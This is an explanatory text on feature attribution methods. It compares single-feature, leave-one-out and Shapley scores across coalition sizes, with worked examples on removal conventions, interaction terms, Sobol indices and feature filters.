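# Leave-one-out, single-feature and Shapley measures of feature influence, compared by coalition size

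## Coalitions of features and what it means to remove one

In machine learning, feature attribution scores a model's inputs, called features, by how much each one influences the model's output. In a model that predicts a patient's risk of death, the features might be age, blood pressure and body weight. Many attribution methods compute a feature's score by removing or adding the feature and measuring how much the output changes.

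How much a model's output changes when a feature is added or removed depends on which other features are present. A single-feature measure adds the feature to an empty set, while a leave-one-out measure removes it from the full set. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit, averages the feature's effect over these two cases and every case in between. These measures can give the same feature of the same model very different scores. Comparing them requires first defining the model's output when only some of its features are present, and there is more than one way to do this.

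### From a model to a value function

Most trained models accept only complete inputs, so a model fitted to twelve columns of a spreadsheet typically has no output for a row with only seven filled in. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, contrast this with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. Game theorists call this relationship a coalitional game, a function that assigns a number to every group of players, in this case employees. The company could in principle observe its profit with half the staff at home, but an analyst has to construct an ordinary model's output with half its inputs missing.

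Let D be the set of all d features. A coalition S is any subset of D; its members count as present and the other features as absent. A value function v gives each coalition a number v(S), such as the model's output or accuracy when only the features in S are known.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds that three choices define each of 26 existing methods: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure while they are missing, and how to summarise the results. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and the paper compares more than 60 new methods made this way. For example, occlusion, a technique for image classifiers, sets a patch of the image to zero (the removal), looks at the prediction for that one image (the behaviour), and scores the patch by how much the prediction falls when only that patch is missing (the summary).

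The method of removing features and the model behaviour being measured together determine the value function v. For d features, v has 2^d values, more than a million for twenty features, so it has to be summarised. Single-feature, leave-one-out and Shapley measures are all such summaries, and they can be compared for a fixed v. Changing v can change the scores from all three. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

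### Four ways to remove a feature

Covert and colleagues set a minimal standard for removal. The result must not depend on the value of an absent feature, and it must equal the model's ordinary output when every feature is present. Some established techniques do not meet this standard. For instance, blurring part of an image leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so the supposedly absent pixels still affect the result.

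Below, f denotes the model, x the input under study, x_S the values of its present features, R the set of absent features, and X a random draw from the data.

Conditional removal averages the output over the values that the absent features tend to take given the present ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If weight is present and body mass index is absent, the average includes only indices that are plausible for a person of that weight. Interventional removal averages over the overall distribution of the absent features, regardless of the present ones, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. In practice, an analyst copies the absent values from randomly chosen rows of the dataset, which can pair an adult weight of 50 kilograms with a body mass index of 40. Baseline removal takes the absent values from a single reference input b, such as all zeros or the mean of each column, so v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). Refitting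 trains a new model, f_S, on only the columns in S, so v(S) = f_S(x_S).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model small enough to work out by hand. There are two binary features, which are always equal to each other and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it never reads x2. Their calculation covers conditional and interventional removal, and the other two conventions follow just as easily. For the input (1, 1) the values are:

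| Removal | Neither known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refitting, with labels equal to x1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two conventions differ in the column for x2. Under conditional removal, knowing x2 is as good as knowing x1, since each determines the other. Under interventional removal, knowing x2 gives no information about the output, because the average over x1 does not depend on x2.

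Refitting matches conditional removal here only because the labels always agree with x1. If they agreed in only four cases out of five and the model under study were still f = x1, a model refitted to x2 by least squares would output 0.8 when x2 is 1. Conditional removal would still give 1, f's own average output. Covert and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide when every model involved is the best possible one for its features. Real models fall short of that, so Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to treat a set of refitted models as an explanation of the original.

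Janzing and colleagues regard the credit that conditional removal gives to x2 as a plain error. They argue that an algorithm's inputs are causes of its output, and that one finds the effect of a cause by setting it by hand and leaving the other inputs to their natural distribution, which is interventional removal. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional removal, at least for anyone who wants the results to describe the data. A model's outputs usually estimate probabilities or averages, and only conditional removal makes the estimates for different coalitions consistent with each other under the laws of probability, given how the features are actually distributed.

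*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an awkward case for interventional removal too. Two features are again always equal, but the model is now f = x1 − x2 and the target is pure noise with variance 1. The output is 0 on every real row, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling the x1 column, a common way to carry out interventional removal of one feature, raises the error to 3, so x1 looks important although it has no connection with the target. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the purpose, because the function does use x1 and its output would change if the two columns ever differed.

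*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of convention depends on the purpose and that neither is right in general. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality from health survey data. The model does not use body mass index, yet attributions with conditional removal give the index high importance because it correlates with influential features such as arm circumference and systolic blood pressure. A developer debugging the model would find that score misleading, but an auditor looking for a protected attribute that enters through its correlates would want this kind of score.

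Conditional and interventional removal agree when the features are independent. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, also prove that for a linear model, interventional removal equals a fixed baseline at the feature means. Other baselines are harder to defend because the result can depend on how a feature is coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a gender feature and an all-zeros baseline. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes them as 1.

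The choice of removal method also depends on practical difficulty. Conditional removal requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for every coalition. A dataset may contain only one person who is 5.879 feet tall, which is too few to estimate that distribution directly, so analysts use auxiliary models whose errors are hard to check. Refitting the model for every coalition takes up to 2^d training runs for d features. Interventional removal requires only the original model and some rows of data.

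### One prediction or a whole dataset

The table for the two binary features gives a local explanation, in which v(S) is the model's output for a single input and a feature matters if it raises or lowers that output. A global explanation usually concerns accuracy over a dataset. If F(X_S) is the output after removal, Y the true label and L a loss function, the value becomes v(S) = −E[L(F(X_S), Y)]. The minus sign gives coalitions with lower loss a higher value. Many definitions also add the loss of a model with no features, so that the empty coalition has value 0.

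A feature's local and global scores can have opposite signs. Take f = x1 again, and let the labels be coin flips unrelated to either feature. Locally, at the input (1, 1), knowing x1 raises the output from 1/2 to 1. Globally, knowing x1 raises the mean squared error from 1/4 to 1/2, because the prediction changes from a constant 1/2 to a 0 or 1 that is wrong half the time. Fumagalli and colleagues describe another global option that needs no labels, the variance of the output across the dataset. This measures how much a feature changes the predictions, whether or not they become more accurate.

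A global score may also measure different kinds of importance. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that produced the model, and to the real relationship between features and target. Shuffling a column measures its importance to the fitted model, while refitting without it measures its importance to the learning algorithm, which can compensate by using correlated columns.

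Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on 731 days of bike-rental records with 12 features, and it explained 90% of the variance in the test data. They scored each feature by how much the squared error rose when it was removed, once by shuffling its column and once by refitting the forest without it. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six both times, but in a different order. Both rankings are based on squared error and use the same leave-one-out summary, so the difference comes from how the features were removed.

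### What a feature adds to a coalition

Given v, the basic quantity is the marginal contribution of a feature i to a coalition S that does not contain it, defined as v(S with i) − v(S). In the company example, this is the extra profit on a day when one more employee joins those already at work. It can be negative, and its sign can depend on S. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a sentiment analysis language model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the score when added to an empty sentence and raised it when added to all the other words, where it softens the effect of "bad".

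This made-up example has three features, A, B and C. A coalition's value increases by 4 if it contains A, B or both. C adds 1 on its own, or 3 alongside A, B or both.

| Coalition | From A or B | From C | From C together with A or B | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
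| B, C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

A and B are exact duplicates, so swapping them changes no value in the table. They are also redundant, because they are worth less together (4) than the sum of their separate values (8). A and C are complementary, because they are worth more together (7) than the sum of their separate values (5). Duplicates like A and B arise when two columns record the same measurement and the analyst removes features conditionally or by refitting. Under interventional removal, B would have no value if the model used only A.

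*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) similarly distinguishes OR-type relations, where other features already supply what a feature contributes, from AND-type relations, where other features amplify its contribution. A single score can obscure this difference. On real tabular data, 45–57% of the feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based scores received different labels in Oh's classification.

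In the three-feature table, A adds 4 to the empty coalition. It adds 0 to B, which already supplies everything A would, and 6 to C, which is its own 4 plus the bonus of 2. It also adds 0 to B and C together. The model, the removal convention and the behaviour under study are the same in all four cases, and only the coalition that A joins differs. Any single number for A therefore depends on how much weight the method gives to contributions to the empty coalition, to nearly complete coalitions and to those in between.

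## The average contribution at each coalition size

A feature makes one marginal contribution to every coalition it can join, which comes to 2^(d−1) of them. Sorting them by the size of the coalition and averaging within each size leaves only d numbers per feature. For a feature i and a size k from 0 to d−1, the average contribution at size k is

Δ_k(i) = [1 / C(d−1, k)] × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)],

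where the sum runs over all coalitions S of exactly k features other than i. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n, so C(d−1, k) is the number of coalitions in the sum. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, use the same average but index it by j = k+1, the size of the coalition after i has joined.

The first number, Δ_0(i), is the single-feature measure, and the last, Δ_{d−1}(i), is the leave-one-out measure. Each of these two sizes has only one coalition, so neither measure involves any averaging. The sizes in between have far more. With 21 features, a feature can join 184,756 different coalitions of size 10. The Shapley value is the plain mean of the whole sequence,

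φ(i) = [Δ_0(i) + Δ_1(i) + … + Δ_{d−1}(i)] / d,

so each size counts equally, however many coalitions it contains. (Unequal weights on the sizes give the other semivalues.)

Many accounts instead define the Shapley value by random orderings. The features arrive one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the change in v when it arrives. Both definitions give the same number. Feature i is equally likely to take any position in the order, so the number of features ahead of it, k, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to d−1. For a given k, every set of k other features is equally likely to be the group ahead of i, so i's expected credit is Δ_k(i). The overall expectation is the mean of Δ_k(i) over k. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe a 1980 measure that applies this construction to linear regression. It enters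 the variables in all d! orders and averages the improvement in R², the share of variance explained, when a given variable enters.

In the three-feature example, A and B duplicate each other and C earns a bonus alongside either of them. The averages are:

| Feature | Δ_0 | Δ_1 | Δ_2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7/3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7/3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7/3 |

A's middle entry is the mean of its contributions when added to B (0) and to C (6). The single-feature measure ranks A and B well ahead of C, while the leave-one-out measure ranks C first and gives A and B zero. The Shapley value is 7/3 for all three, although A's and C's contributions vary differently with coalition size.

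### Interactions between pairs set the slope

If a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, its sequence is flat and the three measures agree. The sequence can rise or fall only if the feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. The simplest form of that dependence involves one other feature at a time.

Take two features i and j and a context T, a coalition that contains neither. Their pairwise interaction in that context is

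v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

The interaction between features i and j in a context T is what they add to T jointly minus the sum of what each would add to T alone. It is negative when the features are redundant and positive when they are complementary. I_k(i, j) is its mean over all contexts of k features. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, give the example of two eyes in a photograph of a face, which they expect to interact only when enough of the rest of the face is visible.

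They also prove an identity that links these interactions to the average contributions:

Δ_{k+1}(i) − Δ_k(i) = the mean of I_k(i, j) over all features j other than i.

To derive it, we draw j at random from the features other than i, and then draw a context T of k features at random from the features other than i and j. T is then a random coalition of size k without i, so the expected value of v(T with i) − v(T) is Δ_k(i). Adding j to T gives a random coalition of size k+1 without i, so the expected value of v(T with i and j) − v(T with j) is Δ_{k+1}(i). The difference Δ_{k+1}(i) − Δ_k(i) is therefore the pairwise interaction of i and j in the context T, averaged over both draws.

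In the example, when the third feature is absent, the interaction between A and B is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, and the interaction between A and C is 7 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 2. Their mean is −1, so A's average contribution falls from 4 to 3. When the feature outside each pair is present, the interactions are −6 and 0. Their mean is −3, so A's average contribution falls from 3 to 0. C's interaction with each of the other features is 2 when the third feature is absent and 0 when it is present, so C's average contribution rises from 1 to 3 and then stays at 3.

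The changes in feature i's average contribution from each coalition size to the next add up to its leave-one-out score minus its single-feature score. Averaging I_k(i, j) over every context size gives the Shapley interaction index of the pair. Zhang and colleagues show that the sum of these indices over all the other features equals the same difference. For A, the indices are −5 with B and +1 with C, and they sum to −4, which is the drop from its single-feature score of 4 to its leave-one-out score of 0.

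Because the gap is a net figure, a feature can interact strongly and still have equal single-feature and leave-one-out scores. Owen's lecture slides *Sobol’ Indices* (2016) give an example in which three people each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. In pairs, A and B earn 9 million, A and C earn 10 million, and B and C earn 11 million, while all three together earn 15 million. A's average contribution is 4 million alone, 5.5 million when joining one other person, and 4 million when joining both. The single-feature and leave-one-out measures therefore both give A 4 million, but the Shapley value is 4.5 million. So the Shapley value does not have to lie between the other two, and computing only those two can miss interactions at intermediate coalition sizes.

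Dependence between features can create an interaction in v even when the model has none, provided the removal method accounts for that dependence. For example, take the model f = x1 with two columns, where x2 always equals x1. With conditional removal, the columns are redundant, so both have the sequence 1/2, 0. With interventional removal, the sequences are constant across coalition sizes, at 1/2, 1/2 for x1 and 0, 0 for x2.

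Fumagalli and colleagues observed both sources of slope in a simulation with four normally distributed features. The target was 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, which doesn't depend on the fourth feature. They explained the prediction of a correctly specified model at the point where every feature equals 1. With baseline or interventional removal, the single-feature and leave-one-out scores differed because of the product terms. With conditional removal and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, all four features had equally high single-feature scores, including the irrelevant one, and the leave-one-out scores were small because the other three features could stand in for the missing one.

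### Splitting the value into interaction terms

Pairwise interactions in a context of five features mix together effects that involve two, three or up to seven features. To separate them, one can write v as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, in which each term contains only what its group adds beyond all its smaller subgroups. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. With m(T) for the dividend of a group T,

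v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all groups T contained in S,

and this requirement determines every m(T), starting from the smallest groups. In the example, m(A) = 4, m(B) = 4 and m(C) = 1. The pair A and B has the dividend 4 − 8 = −4, which corrects for counting their shared value twice. The pairs A and C and B and C each have 2, the bonus. These six terms add up to 9, but the value of all three features is 7, so the group of three has a dividend of −2. It cancels the second bonus, since C earns only one however many partners it has.

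When i joins a coalition S, the value gains exactly those dividends whose group contains i and whose other members are all in S already. Consider a group that joins i to t other features. The share of size-k coalitions that contain all t of them is C(d−1−t, k−t) / C(d−1, k), which simplifies to

C(k, t) / C(d−1, t).

This is the weight of the dividend in Δ_k(i). It is 0 when k is smaller than t, because a coalition of k features cannot contain the group's t other members, and it rises to 1 when every other feature is present. The dividend's weight in the Shapley value is the average of these weights over k. C(0, t), C(1, t), …, C(d−1, t) add up to C(d, t+1), and dividing by d and by C(d−1, t) leaves 1/(t+1). The Shapley value therefore splits each dividend equally among the t+1 members of its group.

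The terms that involve A confirm the sequence found earlier:

| Group | Dividend | Weight in Δ_0 | Weight in Δ_1 | Weight in Δ_2 | Weight in Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | −4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, C | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, B, C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Weighted sum | | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7/3 |

With the same weights, C's average contribution is 1 when it joins no other features, 1 + 4/2 = 3 when it joins one, and 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 when it joins both. Its Shapley value is 1 + 4/2 − 2/3 = 7/3.

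When there are many features, interactions among large groups of them contribute mainly at large coalition sizes. Suppose there are 101 features and a coalition contains 50 of the 100 features other than i. At that size, a dividend that joins i to one other feature has weight 0.5, one that joins it to two others has weight 0.25, and one that joins it to five others has weight 0.03. In the Shapley value, that six-feature dividend has weight 1/6, and nearly all of this comes from coalitions that contain well over half the features. A method that samples only small and medium coalitions would miss most of it.

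Fumagalli and colleagues reach the same weights using the functional analysis of variance, a statistical technique that writes a function as a constant plus one function for each feature, one for each pair, and so on. They prove that, for explanations of a single prediction, each Harsanyi dividend equals the value of the corresponding function at that input. They call a feature's single-feature score its pure effect, its Shapley value its partial effect, and its leave-one-out score its full effect. The pure effect gives each interaction involving the feature a weight of 0, the partial effect gives it one divided by the number of features in the interaction, and the full effect gives it 1.

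They illustrate this with f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 and independent features with mean zero, so each product in the formula is also a term of the decomposition. The pure effect of the first feature is x1, its partial effect is x1 + x1·x2/2 + x1·x2·x3/3, and its full effect is x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3. The weights above give an average of x1 + x1·x2/2 at the middle size, which does not yet include the triple product. At the input (1, 1, 1), the averages at the three sizes are 1, 1.5 and 3, and their mean is 11/6.

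The same study includes a real-data example, a boosted-tree model of California house prices. The value function was the variance of the predictions with interventional removal. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, most of which came from interactions with latitude and longitude. A single-feature ranking would have put income near the bottom, but a leave-one-out ranking would not. Latitude and longitude each had a strong effect individually, but their interaction was negative, so they were partly redundant on that measure.

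### When the order of the three measures is fixed

The three measures can come in any order in general, but common assumptions about v fix it. One is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity: a feature never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it. This is equivalent to every pairwise interaction being zero or negative in every context. By the slope identity, Δ_k(i) then never rises with k, and a mean cannot exceed the first term of a falling sequence or drop below the last. For every feature,

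single-feature score ≥ Shapley value ≥ leave-one-out score.

Under increasing returns, or supermodularity, every pairwise interaction is zero or positive, and both inequalities reverse. The three-feature example has neither property, because A is redundant with B and complementary with C. A's values happen to follow the original order, and C's follow the reversed order.

The result does not need full submodularity. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, consider both properties unlikely to hold in computer vision. In their study of misleading image regions, they assume only that the region's average contribution does not rise with coalition size, which they call average marginal monotonicity. Individual interactions can then have either sign as long as they do not make this average rise, and the inequalities above still hold for that region.

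These inequalities compare different scores of the same feature, so the measures can still rank features differently. If we remove the bonus from the three-feature example, C always adds exactly 1 and the value function has diminishing returns. A and B each have the sequence 4, 2, 0, and C has 1, 1, 1. The single-feature measure and the Shapley value rank A above C, but leave-one-out ranks C above A.

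Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are a well-studied case of the increasing order. They come from sensitivity analysis, which asks how much of the uncertainty in the output of a simulation is due to uncertainty about each input. The value of a coalition is the output variance it explains, v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]). If the inputs are independent, each Harsanyi dividend is itself a variance, the part of the output variance due to that group's joint effect alone, so none is negative. The first-order Sobol index is Δ_0(i) and the total index is Δ_{d−1}(i), both usually divided by the total variance. Since the weight of every dividend rises with k, the sequence cannot fall, and

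first-order index ≤ Shapley value ≤ total index.

Owen derived this in 2014 and adds that it holds in any game whose dividends are all non-negative. The three-person team in the same slides does not meet this condition, because its three-way dividend is 15 − 12 − 6 = −3 million francs.

Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, tighten the upper bound: with independent inputs, the Shapley value is at most the midpoint of the two indices. The reason is that the Shapley value includes at most half of any interaction term, while the midpoint always includes exactly half. They report Shapley values for a standard test case, the Ishigami function

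Y = sin(X1)·(1 + X3⁴/10) + 7·sin²(X2),

with inputs drawn independently and uniformly between −π and π, plus a fourth input that has no effect. Its only interaction is between X1 and X3 and accounts for 24.4% of the variance. The remaining entries follow from the dividend weights:

| Input | Δ_0 (first-order) | Δ_1 | Δ_2 | Δ_3 (total) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.314 | 0.395 | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.436 |
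| X2 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.244 | 0.122 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X2 makes the largest average contribution to coalitions of size 0 and 1, and X1 makes the largest from size 2 onwards. X2's Shapley value is higher than X1's by less than one percentage point. X3 has no first-order effect, but its interaction with X1 accounts for almost a quarter of the variance.

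The first-order indices add up to 0.756 and the total indices to 1.244. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum criticize both indices because they don't add up to the total variance, and note that analysts often report the two together because neither handles interactions adequately. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends the two indices as practical-to-compute bounds on the Shapley value when the inputs are independent. Plischke and colleagues say that if the two are close, there is little need to compute the Shapley value as well.

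Dependence between the inputs can reverse the order. Owen and Prieur consider f = x1, where x1 and x2 are normally distributed with correlation ρ and x1 has variance 1. Knowing x2 explains ρ² of the variance if x1 is unknown and nothing if x1 is known, so x2 has the sequence ρ², 0 and a Shapley value of ρ²/2. The sequence for x1 is 1, 1−ρ². Both sequences fall as the coalition grows, so the first-order index is the upper bound and the total index is the lower bound.

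### Contributions as information

For a classifier, the averages have a direct interpretation in terms of information. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y, usually measured in bits. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | W) is the reduction for someone who already knows W.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, measure the value of a coalition by how much it reduces a model's loss. With cross-entropy loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the true label a low probability, they show that v(S) = I(Y; X_S). The result requires conditional removal and an optimal model, one that outputs the true probability of each label given the features. A feature's marginal contribution to S is then I(Y; X_i | X_S), what the feature reveals about the label to someone who already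 knows S. The three measures become:

| Measure | Value for an optimal classifier |
|---|---|
| Single-feature | I(Y; X_i) |
| Leave-one-out | I(Y; X_i given all other features) |
| Shapley value | I(Y; X_i given X_S), averaged over S within each size and then over sizes |

None of these contributions can be negative. A similar result holds for squared error, with explained variance in place of information. A real model only approximates these values, and its contributions can be negative, as in the earlier example with coin-flip labels.

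The sign of the slope now depends on two kinds of dependence between features. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves that, when a neural network outputs a probability distribution, the interaction between two inputs can be written as a mutual information among the two inputs and the output. For the optimal classifier, the interaction of i and j in the context S works out to

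I(X_i; X_j | Y, X_S) − I(X_i; X_j | X_S).

Both terms measure the information that the two features share about each other. The first measures it once the label is known and makes the sequence rise, while the second measures it before the label is known and makes the sequence fall.

If the features are independent given the label, the first term is always zero and returns diminish. The naive Bayes classifier relies on this assumption, which also fits two medical tests that make unrelated errors. Suppose half the patients are ill and each test is right 90% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. One test provides 0.53 bits of information about the diagnosis. The second adds only 0.21 bits, because the first already largely predicts its result. Each test has a single-feature score of 0.53, a Shapley value of 0.37 and a leave-one-out score of 0.21.

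If the features are instead independent of one another overall, the second term is always zero and returns increase with coalition size. The extreme case is a label that equals 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. One coin alone provides no information about the label, but the two together determine it. Each coin therefore has a single-feature score of 0, a leave-one-out score of 1 bit and a Shapley value of half a bit. Most real datasets satisfy neither assumption, so the direction of the slope has to be measured in each model.

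### Reversing the game

Instead of counting the value that a coalition provides, one can count the value that disappears without it. This defines the dual game,

w(S) = v(D) − v(D without S).

In the dual game w, the marginal contribution of i to a coalition S is v(D without S) − v(D without S and i). This equals i's marginal contribution in the original game to the features outside S other than i. If S has k members, there are d−1−k such features, so i's average contribution at size k in the dual is Δ_{d−1−k}(i), and the sequence of averages is reversed. In the three-feature example, A's sequence changes from 4, 3, 0 to 0, 3, 4 and C's from 1, 3, 3 to 3, 3, 1. The single-feature and leave-one-out scores swap, and diminishing returns become increasing returns. The Shapley value remains 7/3 for both features because reversing a list does not change its mean.

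Sensitivity analysis uses both versions. The dual of the variance explained by S is E[Var(f(X) | X outside S)], the variance that remains on average when every input outside S is known. Owen and Prieur credit Song and colleagues with showing that the two give the same Shapley values, even when the inputs are dependent. Owen describes the explained variance as what an analyst controls by controlling the inputs in S, and the dual as the most damage an adversary could do with them. Plischke and colleagues use the equivalence to get two estimates of each Shapley value from the same simulation runs, one from each version of the game.

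## Single-feature measures: what a feature tells on its own

The single-feature score of feature i is Δ_0(i) = v(i alone) − v(empty). What this means in practice depends on v. For one prediction with conditional removal, the score is

E[f(X) | X_i = x_i] − E[f(X)],

which is how far the expected prediction shifts once we know x_i. Suppose a model's predicted prices average €300,000 across all houses and €340,000 across houses with a garden. The garden then scores €40,000 for any house that has one, and that figure includes whatever tends to come with a garden, such as more floor space. With interventional removal, the analyst instead gives every house in the data a garden, leaves the rest of each row alone and averages the predictions. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that two standard charts draw these averages over a feature's whole range: the M-plot for conditional removal and the partial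 dependence plot for interventional removal.

For a whole dataset, one can fit a model to feature i alone and compare its error with that of a constant prediction. Burk and colleagues call this leave-one-covariate-in, and *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the name marginal refitting importance. With squared error, the best constant is the mean of Y, which has error Var(Y), and the best function of X_i has error E[Var(Y | X_i)]. The difference is Var(E[Y | X_i]), and dividing it by Var(Y) gives the R² of the best model that uses only X_i.

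The shift in one prediction and the R² for a dataset are closely related. If f is the best possible model, the shift equals E[Y | X_i = x_i] − E[Y], and its mean square over the data is Var(E[Y | X_i]). Kwon and Zou also regard the two as essentially similar.

The result depends on the kind of model one fits to the single feature. A straight line gives the squared correlation between the feature and the target, which captures only linear association. In the Ishigami function, X2 explains 44.2% of the variance on its own, but its term, 7·sin²(X2), is symmetric around zero, so X2 has zero correlation with the output and gets a score of zero from a straight-line fit.

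### Feature filters and the "first" metric

Researchers have long used single-feature scores to discard features before training a model. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) report in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that few fields worked with more than 40 features in 1997, but six years later most papers in their special issue used hundreds or tens of thousands. A typical gene-expression study had fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 measurements per patient. Nobody can search all subsets of that many features. A filter instead scores each feature separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so d features require only d scores and a sort.

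Guyon and Elisseeff cover several scores of this kind, including squared correlation, mutual information with the label, and the error rate of a classifier that applies a threshold to one feature. They note that error rates cannot rank the best features when many of them separate the classes perfectly. They also argue that ranking features one at a time resists overfitting because, although it introduces some bias, its results may vary much less from sample to sample than those of a search over subsets. In their checklist, they recommend a ranking to anyone who needs to assess features individually, and tell everyone else to "do it anyway to get baseline results".

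Statisticians use the same score in regression. Grömping (2015) notes in *Variable importance in regression models* that the psychologist Richard Darlington called a variable's correlation with the response its "validity". The R package relaimpo, which Groemping (2023) documents in *Relative Importance of Regressors in Linear Models*, lists the squared correlation as "first", the variable's contribution when it enters the model before all others. If the variables are uncorrelated, these contributions add up to the full model's R², but otherwise their sum has no useful meaning.

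Adding or dropping other variables does not change this score, which Darlington saw as an advantage. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can change. Grömping reports later authors' objection that a reasonable measure should reflect a variable's contribution both alone and alongside the others. The choice of measure does not always affect which variable ranks first. In her example, which relates fertility in 182 Swiss provinces to five variables, education ranked first on every measure she compared, apart from one that she excluded because it depends on the order of the variables. The sizes of the scores varied widely, however.

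### Shared information counts in full

A single-feature score counts all the information a feature carries about the output, including information that other features also carry. Exact duplicates therefore both get full scores, although leave-one-out scores both at zero. The two medical tests in the earlier example score 0.53 bits each. These scores add up to 1.06 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty in the diagnosis, and the two tests together resolve only 0.74 bits.

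One cannot work out the overlap from the scores themselves. Guyon and Elisseeff show this with pairs of features that look identical one at a time. There are two equally common classes. Both features are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and only the correlation between the features within each class differs. The error rates below are for the best possible classifier, with correlations chosen for easy arithmetic:

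| Correlation within each class | Error with either feature alone | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 16% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 16% | 2% |

When the correlation is 1, the second feature repeats the first one's errors and adds nothing. When it is 0, averaging the two features cancels some of the noise, and when it is negative, averaging cancels more. All six single-feature scores are the same, so a filter based on them cannot rank one pair above another.

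### The exclusive-or

Some features provide no information alone but determine the output together, like the two coins in the earlier example. That function is exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if two bits, x1 and x2, differ and 0 if they match. At the input (1, 0), the output is 1, but if the bits are independent and fair, knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 1/2. Each feature's single-feature score is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, although knowing both raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Each feature has a leave-one-out score of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/4.

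The dataset versions of the measure fail in the same way. A model fitted to either bit alone has an R² of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, while a model fitted to both has an R² of 1 and an accuracy of 100%. Switching between conditional and interventional removal makes no difference, because the bits are independent. A fixed baseline gives non-zero scores, but they are hard to interpret. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), changing either bit alone moves the output from 0 to 1, so both features score 1, even though changing both bits together leaves the output at 0.

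This can make a filter discard the best features in a dataset. Suppose we add a third feature that matches the XOR label 60% of the time, independently of the individual bits. A filter that keeps two of the three features will keep this one and, by chance, one of the bits. The resulting model is 60% accurate, whereas a model using both bits would be 100% accurate. XOR generalises to the parity of d bits, where a feature's average contribution is zero at every coalition size except d−1.

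Guyon and Elisseeff also describe a milder case that is easier to imagine in real data. One feature separates the classes and the other has the same distribution in both, but the two are correlated within each class. The second feature is useless alone, but it helps estimate the noise in the first. If the first feature has a 16% error rate alone and the correlation is 0.8, adding the second reduces the error to 5%.

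Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products of features to the dataset before ranking when an analyst suspects that the features depend on each other. If we code the two XOR bits as −1 and +1, their product determines the label and gets a perfect score. But 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and products of pairs do not help with a parity of three bits.

### A proxy that the model never uses

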